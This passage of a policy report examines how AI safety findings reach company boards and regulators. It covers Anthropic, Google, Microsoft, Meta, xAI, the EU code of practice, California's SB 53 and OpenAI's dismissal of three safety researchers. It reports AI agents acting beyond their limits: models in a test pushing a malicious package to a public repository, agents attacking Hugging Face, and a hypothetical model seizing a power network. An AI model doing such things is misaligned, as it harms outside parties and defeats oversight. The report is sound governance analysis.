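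By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, and it analysed them that month in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

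The Associated Press does not report who at Anthropic first noticed the break-ins, who ordered the pause or when the directors and trustees heard. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on July 21, nine days before Anthropic's first announcement. Anthropic may have checked its old tests after reading about OpenAI's incident, or its staff may have already raised the alarm, and the reporting line deserves credit only in the second case.

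It is hard to tell from the RSP what should have happened. The policy has no equivalent of Boeing's 24-hour rule for telling the board about an incident. It requires prompt notice only when an investigation has substantiated a report of noncompliance, and a badly configured test is not obviously a breach of the RSP. Otherwise, the trustees might learn of the incident at their next briefing, and the directors from a risk report that could be months away.

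Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for employees, but describes it as being for incidents involving harmful uses of its services. A test of the company's own model does not fit that description well. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers the response to safety incidents and may set a faster route. News this serious very probably reached the chief executive quickly, and he could have told the other directors the same day, but the board would then have heard it through an executive, despite the company having a trust and an RSO.

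### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views by September 13.

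Coxon did not accuse anyone of hiding a test result or ignoring a report. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports an interview in which Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would later because a company under pressure to race might "skip steps in the oversight process". The interview mentions no attempt to use the noncompliance channel or to contact a director or trustee, so his resignation is not evidence that those routes failed. He had been at the company for only four months, in a job outside safety, and may have seen little of its oversight. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

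Coxon's more troubling claim was that executives already understood the danger. He said they "express fear privately" but choose more moderate words for the press. Senior colleagues largely backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". All three wrote under their own names, which suggests that senior staff, at least, can disagree with the company openly.

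A better reporting line would not have answered this complaint, because Dario Amodei already knew of the warning. He said on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They differed over what to do, as Coxon thought that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. On September 12, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, but specified that this did not mean halting training. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

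The noncompliance channel was also a poor fit, because version 3.4 does not forbid racing. Coxon could have taken his concern to Anthropic's internal forum for safety suggestions or written to the trustees. If the trustees had agreed, they could have asked for an external review of the next risk report, refused to approve one that relied heavily on competitors' behaviour, or filled the empty board seat with someone who shared his view.

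## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: executive review inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI build frontier models inside companies that also sell advertising, software or rocket launches. A safety finding there may pass through more layers of management than at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the directors also oversee many other businesses. Google's safety framework does not name the body that decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. Alphabet, Google's parent company, leaves AI oversight to its full board, and the charters of its audit and risk committees do not mention AI. In June 2026, less than 4 per cent of shareholder votes supported a proposal to change this.

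### How Google approves a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. For some dangers it also sets lower "tracked" levels, where the harm could be significant but not severe. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control.

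Suppose Google had developed the hypothetical model that took over an electricity network. Staff would test it for dangerous abilities before its first release outside the company. If the results crossed an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical level, staff would assess how close the model was to that level and draw up a response plan. If the model had reached the critical level, they would add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case. Google could release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" had judged the remaining risk acceptable.

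The framework does not specify whether this function is a committee of safety specialists, a group of senior executives or a single person. It also leaves out who appoints its members and whether they answer for the product's launch too. OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the chief executive or his delegate, but a Google engineer would need internal documents to find out who can refuse approval.

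Version 3.1 added a three-sentence description of Google's governance structure. In it, Google promises clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The description mentions no council, officer or director. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall but calls this section "thin". Google's internal rules may well be much more precise, but outsiders can't check whether the company followed a procedure they haven't seen.

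For risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires this approval only for releases outside the company. Staff could use the power-network model internally, and researchers could continue to develop it, as long as Google judged that it had adequately protected the model's files from theft. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own employees. Models that could automate AI research or evade oversight also need approval for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security systems.

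OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. Google's framework defines internal deployment as a release to employees for internal use, which might not include such a test. A similar test at Google could therefore go ahead without the governance function considering it, although other internal reviews might apply.

When the function weighs the remaining risk, it may take competitors into account. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may decide that its own release would add little danger. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument. Google's framework has no such requirement, so the function could accept the argument without telling a director. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken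 standards across the industry.

Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The framework contains no matching commitment to tell Alphabet's directors. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the framework each year, along with an assessment of how well Google has followed it. These bodies may include the board or one of its committees, but the framework does not specify.

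### What Alphabet's board oversees

Alphabet counts seven of its ten directors as independent. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) says that the board discusses AI strategy regularly and extensively at its full meetings. The board also receives an annual company-wide risk assessment. The independent directors meet without chief executive Sundar Pichai at every regular board meeting, whereas OpenAI's independent directors had to arrange in secret to talk without their chief executive in 2023.

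The role of Alphabet's board committees in overseeing AI has changed. In 2024 the board said regular reports from its Audit and Compliance Committee and senior management kept it involved in AI strategy (Alphabet, 2024). In October 2025 Alphabet split that committee's work between two committees. The *Audit Committee* charter covers finance and the reliability and capacity of the company's infrastructure, and the *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter covers the "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". Neither charter mentions AI or catastrophic risk, though a danger from a model could count as an operational risk. The board told shareholders in 2026 that the risk committee helps oversee AI-related risks "as needed".

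Alphabet created the board risk committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit against its leaders over alleged antitrust violations, not because of concern about AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the settlement required the company to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. Alphabet also had to set up a committee of senior vice presidents that reports to Pichai on regulatory matters. Judge Rita Lin called the board committee one of the settlement's three main elements at a July 2025 hearing (transcript published by Alphabet, 2025). She entered the final judgment on October 22, the day Alphabet adopted the committee's charter. The court can still enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

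On paper, the risk committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers. Managers must give it any information it reasonably requests.

However, the charter could keep AI off the committee's agenda because it excludes risks that the full board oversees directly, and the board describes AI as one of those. A committee member could reasonably assume the full board was dealing with a dangerous model, while the other directors assumed the committee would raise any problem. Critics of the three lines model worry about the same kind of gap between groups responsible for checking risks.

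The table shows what the framework, the two charters and the 2026 proxy statement disclose about how Google's test results reach Alphabet's directors.

| Question | Answer in these documents |
|---|---|
| Who approves a release? | An "appropriate governance function"; its members are not disclosed |
| Who can stop a training run? | Not disclosed |
| Which directors oversee AI risk? | The full board, with help from the risk committee "as needed" |
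| How often do directors hear about risk? | The risk committee meets at least four times a year; how often it discusses AI safety is not disclosed |
| Which findings must reach directors, and how soon? | Not disclosed |
| Can a safety officer go to directors alone? | Managers with authority over risk and compliance may contact the risk committee at any time; whether this includes the head of AI safety is not disclosed |

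Alphabet's charter allows managers to contact the committee, which is more generous than anything in Anthropic's published policy on its Responsible Scaling Officer's access to directors, but it doesn't require them to. A bank's chief risk officer, by contrast, would break a rule by hiding a serious weakness from the board's risk committee. The proxy statement's examples of people who meet the Alphabet committee privately are the chief legal officer and the chief compliance officer, who work mainly on legal compliance.

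### The shareholder proposal on AI oversight

The 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to add AI to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would formally oversee how responsibly the company develops and releases AI, particularly where AI might affect human rights, and would discuss significant matters with the full board. SHARE, a Canadian responsible-investment association, filed the proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan and argued that a formal mandate would allow "timely escalation when risks arise". Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) had supported a similar request two years earlier because it could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between Alphabet's AI principles and its financial goals.

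Alphabet gave its audit committee formal responsibility for civil and human rights in 2020, but removed that wording when it rewrote the charters in October 2025. The new proposal also objected to this change, which the shareholders thought left nobody clearly accountable for such risks just as the company was investing far more in AI.

The board recommended voting against the proposal. It said the full board already oversaw AI, so every director was accountable and not just the members of one committee, and that broad charters let the committees adapt as new risks appear. It also pointed to its "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" and to the reports Google already publishes on its AI models. In a reply published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, the proposal's supporters noted that the board had clarified its oversight of AI for the first time since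 the October changes.

The board's point about flexibility is reasonable, since a charter that listed every technology would soon be out of date. But AI is a major concern for a company whose chief executive has built its strategy around it. The audit committee may also have been the wrong group to oversee AI. Audit committees already have heavy workloads, and members who are experts in finance may miss other kinds of risk, as Bloomberg Law points out. An investor could therefore have wanted stronger oversight of AI and still voted against this proposal.

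The proposal had almost no chance of passing because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together decide any ordinary vote. They own most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Page has 27.4 per cent of the total votes and Brin has 25.3 per cent. Both are directors, and the board opposed all ten shareholder proposals.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share supported the board.

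| Shareholder proposal, June 2026 | Support | Estimated support without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The charter proposal received 461 million votes in favour and 11.9 billion against. It would have lost badly even without the founders' votes. Outside investors gave much more support to two proposals that asked for reports. They may have preferred getting information themselves to telling the board how to organise its committees, or they may have accepted the board's answer.

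The founders' votes could still affect whether shareholders vote on the charter proposal again. US rules can let a company exclude a repeated proposal if it won less than 5 per cent of the vote the first time. The charter proposal fell below that level only because the count included Class B shares.

### Microsoft's rule for pausing

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, is separate from OpenAI's newer framework of the same name. Microsoft's framework rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each of five dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and escaping human control. Staff look for early signs of these abilities during training, after its main stages and before release, and then at least every six months. If a model shows such signs, they test it more thoroughly.

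Microsoft gives models rated high or critical further review and more safeguards, and retests them until the rating falls to medium or low. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it has committed to pause both development and deployment until better safeguards exist. This commitment is firmer than Google's, because Google's framework does not specify when the company would stop developing a model. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever assigns the rating, since a manager could avoid a pause without overruling anyone by persuading the test team to change "high" to "medium".

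At Microsoft, experts independent of the team developing a model decide whether to bring in outside testers, so the product team cannot rule out external testing to save time. Microsoft's framework also appears to include a role similar to an executive risk officer's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found only a brief mention of that role, so it is hard to judge how independent the person in it is.

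Microsoft's board has a more formal role than Alphabet's committees do. According to the Alphabet shareholders' proposal, Microsoft is among several companies that have given at least one board committee responsibility for AI or its risks. Executives still handle the daily work, and Microsoft describes its management of responsible AI as starting with chief executive Satya Nadella and extending down through senior leaders. The committee's knowledge of a particular model would therefore depend heavily on what those leaders chose to report, unless its members asked for more.

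Microsoft has also tried sharing the review with another company. Its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI let people from both companies judge OpenAI's models, which in principle is an advantage over a purely internal council. But Microsoft had a commercial reason to approve the models because it wanted to put them in its own products, and it tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved.

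The 2026 framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself, along with other companies' models that Microsoft retrains using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells with few changes would therefore usually fall outside these tests, although Microsoft's general AI rules would still apply. For such a model, Microsoft's directors would presumably depend on safety findings that had first passed through OpenAI's reporting line.

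### Meta and xAI: who controls the board?

Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes both in the list of twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, only four contained anything like an executive risk officer, and Meta's, xAI's and Google DeepMind's did not.

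At Meta, a reporting line to the board would be a weaker check than at most companies, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most shareholder votes. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote them out. Sam Altman could not vote out OpenAI's directors when they dismissed him in 2023.

A safety officer at Meta might still have good reason to tell the directors about a danger in a model. The directors could question Zuckerberg, ask for an outside review or resign in protest, though he could release the model anyway.

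At Alphabet, by contrast, Page and Brin hold the voting power while Pichai runs the company. If a warning got past Pichai to the two of them and they took it seriously, they could replace him. All three sit on the board's Executive Committee, which handles some high-level business matters between senior management and the board but held no meetings in 2025.

xAI's position changed in February 2026, when it became part of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded and runs. xAI had published its framework while it was a separate company. Since the merger, the most senior directors above its safety staff have been SpaceX's, who must also oversee launches and a satellite internet service. They are used to dangerous technology, which may help. But every director will learn about an exploding rocket within minutes, whereas a worrying test result reaches them only if somebody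 passes it on.

### Do executives know best?

The case for executive review is stronger at a large company than at a small one. Google admits that its risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and the specialists who designed a test can interpret its results better than a director who meets them four times a year. Google also has large security, legal and compliance departments, which can examine a model without involving the board.

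Directors of a conglomerate have very little time for any one product. Alphabet earned $403 billion in revenue in 2025, more than half of it from search. Suppose its risk committee holds four three-hour meetings a year and spends a sixth of that time, or two hours, on AI safety. If Google released four important models that year, the committee could spend 30 minutes on each, and some models would come out between meetings. A committee that tried to approve every model would either delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety or approve them after a cursory look.

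A large company may also find it easier to delay a model. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for most of their income, but Alphabet could postpone one for a month and still earn billions from search advertising. This argument has weakened as Alphabet has committed more money to AI, because executives who have spent heavily will be under pressure to show results. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 74 per cent in 2025 to $91.4 billion, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* links many of the shareholders' concerns to the data centres it is building.

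Lack of time is a good reason for directors not to approve every model, but it does not justify keeping serious findings from them. Google could tell the risk committee within a day whenever a model reached a critical level or the governance function rejected safety staff's advice. Either message would take a few minutes to read. Boeing, whose board also oversaw a large and complicated business, adopted a 24-hour rule for serious incidents.

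If time is the main problem, a committee that deals only with AI safety, like OpenAI's, would help more than a full board with a long agenda. Alphabet's risk committee has the same three members as its Audit Committee, which met 13 times in 2025. One of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the compensation committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. John Hennessy, a computer scientist who chairs the full board, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering, are not on the risk committee, though Alphabet lets any director attend its meetings.

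The argument about expertise is also hard to reconcile with Alphabet's answer to shareholders. If its directors have unparalleled technical knowledge, they should be able to understand a summary of a dangerous test result, and if they don't, they need an adviser who works for them and not for Pichai. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an overloaded board leaves real authority with whichever manager has the facts. That may be sensible for a search engine, where a mistake mostly hurts Alphabet, but releasing a model that helps people attack power networks could mostly hurt people outside the company.

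Delaware law gives directors another reason to be cautious. In the Blue Bell case, the court was not satisfied with operations reports in which managers could choose whether to mention food safety. A promise to discuss AI "strategy" regularly could leave Alphabet's managers with much the same choice about AI safety. Alphabet's directors could reply that Blue Bell sold only ice cream, while no single AI model is critical to Alphabet. That argument might well succeed today, but it will become less convincing as the company builds Gemini, its main family of models, into search and most of its other products.

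Alphabet could test its executives' reviews without changing any charter. The head of its internal audit team already meets the Audit Committee's chair privately at least once a quarter, and the committee oversees the team's annual plan. The auditors could choose several recent releases and check whether the governance function had approved each one, what evidence it had seen and whether anyone had disagreed. They would not need to decide whether a model was dangerous. The directors would then know whether the process worked as described, and executives would still make the decisions.

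## What the law requires boards to be told, and how employees can reach them

Alphabet does not disclose which safety findings must reach its directors. For a long time no AI law required any developer to have a rule about what directors must be told, but that has started to change. An EU code of practice calls for directors to oversee the most serious risks from AI models, and California requires large developers to pass employees' warnings to their directors every quarter. Neither sets a deadline for telling directors about a dangerous test result.

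### Four responsibilities under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale, on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies one way to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter separates four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company.

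| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer |
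| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Ownership, monitoring and assurance closely match the roles of product teams, risk specialists and internal auditors in the three lines model. A company that assigns responsibilities this way counts as having defined them clearly enough. It may divide the work differently to suit its structure, and smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

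The rule about the monitoring executive could have helped in the invented case of the model that took over a power network. The team lead in that case left five interrupted attempts out of a report, and a lead who works for the executive in charge of the launch has more reason to do that. Under Commitment 8, the people who assess risk would answer to an executive with no product to release. But that executive could still depend on the chief executive for pay and promotion, and the commitment does not require private meetings with directors. US banking rules are stricter because a large bank's chief risk officer must report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

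Of the four responsibilities, only assurance carries an explicit duty to inform the overseers. They must be told whether the company's processes and safeguards are judged adequate, but they need not be told the result of any particular test. An auditor could truthfully tell the directors that the company tests its models properly without mentioning that one model had seized control of a network in three of twenty attempts. A good auditor would probably mention it, but the directors would be relying on the auditor's judgement.

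The code is much more specific about what companies must tell regulators than about what they must tell their boards. Under Commitment 9, a company has two days to make a first report to the EU's AI Office of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Commitment 8 sets no equivalent deadline for telling directors. Most companies would surely tell their board about a disaster before writing to a regulator, but the code sets no deadline for telling either about a near miss that isn't a reportable incident.

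Commitment 8 also requires the company's leadership to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The code does not fix an amount for each role, but everyone with a responsibility should get what is appropriate for the risks of the company's models. Overseers mainly need information and someone to help them interpret it, whereas a monitoring team that doubts a test result also needs enough computing power to rerun the test. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had no publicly known staff of its own in September 2026, which would be hard to reconcile with the commitment if OpenAI relied on the committee for oversight under the code.

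The commitment's last part concerns "risk culture", or how people in the company treat danger in practice. In a healthy culture, anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so, people use the internal channels, and the company acts on what they report. A company should also remind staff of its whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. These signs are useful because staff may not trust a channel that looks excellent on paper, as the expert panel found when it interviewed Boeing's employees.

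METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for companies that want to follow the code. It is written as if by an imaginary developer and has separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* has a short section on responsibilities and none on the other two. It assigns oversight for EU purposes to a board, but does not name who owns the risks, who monitors them or who provides assurance. OpenAI may well have told the AI Office more than it has published.

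### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission (2025), signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. A company that does not follow the code can show that it complies by other appropriate means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

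The Act does not require a board committee for systemic risk. If a signatory ignored Commitment 8, the Commission would have to decide whether the company had broken the underlying duty to assess and reduce risk, and the company could argue that its own arrangement worked just as well. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will judge a reporting line. A missed deadline or a missing report will probably be much easier to prove than that a board was badly informed.

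### Can an Irish board oversee decisions made in California?

The code gives developers considerable room to choose who oversees systemic risk. For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns that oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, although the company develops those models in San Francisco.

The choice makes legal sense. The AI Act places its duties on the provider, so the Irish company has to comply, and its directors have good reason to ask whether it does. At least on paper, they could also refuse to let the company offer a model. OpenAI would then lose access to a very large market or have to find another way into it. The threat of a refusal might persuade executives in California to add a safeguard.

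But a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors, so Irish directors who refused a model might lose their seats. Also, by the time anyone asks them about offering the power-network model in Europe, the company may have finished training it and staff in San Francisco may have used it for months. A model that escaped or was stolen during that period could attack a European power company whether or not the Irish board had approved its release. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents' behaviour came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have had a reason to ask the Irish directors about it.

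The Irish directors may also know very little. Under the published framework, they receive material changes to the framework itself, but they have no stated right to see test results, question the Safety Advisory Group or receive a dissenting opinion. OpenAI must also assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate, and if it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must draw up a plan to fix the problem. The framework does not require that either the Irish board or the SSC be shown the assessment or the plan. Directors would be sure to hear about a failure only if it led to a material change in the framework.

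The independence of the Irish directors also matters, but the framework does not name them. A director who also worked for an executive in San Francisco would be overseeing their own boss's decisions.

The SSC is much better placed to do this job because it can halt a release everywhere and demand reports from OpenAI's leadership. The code lets a company give oversight to more than one independent body, so OpenAI could assign it to the SSC and the Irish board together. The Irish directors could then use the SSC's evidence to concentrate on whether OpenAI meets its European duties. As the framework stands, a subsidiary's board can check whether the European paperwork is in order, but to oversee the risk itself, it would need guaranteed access to people and test results in California.

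### California's anonymous channel

California's *SB 53* requires every large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide a reasonable internal process for employees who see a danger to report it anonymously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law requires companies to open the channel only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls them a "select group of employees". An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, might not have. Contractors do not qualify. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed them from the bill's whistleblower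 protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies can let other people use their channels, and Anthropic's seemed open to some outside partners.

An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The engineer in the invented case could use the channel after learning that the recommendation had left out the interrupted attempts, but might hesitate because three successes against a copied network do not obviously pose a danger that large. A company that wants to hear about early signs should also accept reports of less serious dangers.

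The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. This prevents the company from leaving an unwelcome report unanswered, as companies often do. The channel therefore has to let the company reply without learning who the employee is.

Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. This is probably the closest US law comes to requiring a reporting line to the board for AI safety findings, because executives may not withhold a report they consider too minor. Directors who have read a report would also find it hard to plead ignorance under Delaware's duty of oversight.

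The statute requires the company to share the disclosures and responses themselves. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the duty this way, but Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) refers to "summaries" of the disclosures. The difference matters a lot if an executive writes the summary or shortens it to a bare count like the one Boeing's directors received.

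Quarterly updates can also leave directors waiting up to three months for a report. Suppose the OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet around May 26, 2026 had reported it through such a channel just after the directors' latest update. The company could lawfully have waited until late August to tell the directors, about six weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule requiring companies to send directors the most serious reports within a day, and the rest each quarter, would avoid this delay without giving directors much more to read.

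If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law does not expressly forbid sharing it or specify who should investigate. Other officers still receive the report, even if they work for the accused. If Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo about Sam Altman had gone through a channel like California's, it would have reached Greg Brockman, who sided with Altman, as well as the independent directors. A company could solve this problem by sending any accusation against a senior executive only to independent directors, but the law would need to allow that explicitly.

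SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. For these reports, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation is real, a stricter test than the good faith required for the anonymous channel. LawAI considers the law's major success to be that employees can now report many more kinds of safety problem. These include a developer making materially false statements about its safety framework or not following it. For example, an employee could report a company that published a procedure for reviewing models and then skipped the review.

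If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavy burden, that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. This burden applies only if the employee reported to someone on the law's list, which does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates the same large developers as California's law. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in October that the act could bring the two states' rules into line. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that moved it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

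New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to publish safety frameworks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The shorter deadline could help directors indirectly, since managers will need to find out quickly what happened and will probably warn the board. But unlike California's SB 53, the act doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel or quarterly reports to directors. New York's general labour law already protects workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It therefore protects more people than SB 53 does but doesn't guarantee them a route to the board.

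Neither of two AI bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require a company to tell its directors anything. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations to the government or inside their company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before they release their most advanced models, which would give the government its own evidence about them. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

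### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, describes what each of them did. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases.

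The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not specify what information was involved.

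Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site.

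These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something that the permission did not cover. OpenAI also had good reason to be careful with details that could help someone repeat the attack. But an employee whose job is to answer an investigator's questions will sometimes have to decide on the spot what the investigator needs. Comparing what Korbak shared with any written record of what OpenAI allowed him to share would largely settle the matter, but neither has been made public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

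The letter's main argument does not depend on the answer. The researchers say that staff could previously disagree openly and draw on outside experts, and that if normal conduct can now lead to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. The company's explanation may have reassured people who trust its leaders, but a colleague who deals with outside evaluators could not learn from the public statement what to avoid. The safest response for that colleague is to tell evaluators less.

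### What the dismissals reveal about employee channels

The dispute is poor evidence that OpenAI's internal channels failed. In the published accounts, none of the three was dismissed for reporting a danger through a formal channel. They wrote to the SSC after their dismissal, and the disagreement was about talking to people outside the company. The dispute is also poor evidence that the channels work, since nobody is known to have tested them in this case.

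Korbak's case exposes a gap in the law. METR is not a government authority, a manager at OpenAI or a colleague, so talking to METR would not in itself be a protected disclosure under SB 53. Korbak might have been protected if OpenAI had dismissed him for telling his manager the same thing. Developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators to check their safety claims, but employees who give those evaluators information take a risk that the law does not cover. Lawmakers could protect staff who answer questions from an evaluator the company has invited, while still letting the company forbid them to share information such as passwords or attack methods.

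The SSC was overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so it had a direct interest in knowing why the company had removed METR's technical contact. In its reported statements, OpenAI does not say whether the committee knew about the dismissals beforehand or examined them afterwards. Directors could not sensibly approve every dismissal at a company of OpenAI's size, the way they would approve that of a head of internal audit, but they could ask to be told before the company dismisses one of the few people helping an outside investigator.

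OpenAI could find out whether other employees have become more afraid. The EU code already treats anonymous staff surveys as evidence about risk culture. If OpenAI had run one before the dismissals and repeated it afterwards, the SSC could compare the results instead of choosing between the researchers' fears and the company's reassurances.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

About five weeks after the dispute became public, OpenAI set out new rules for some outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff will study some of OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo.

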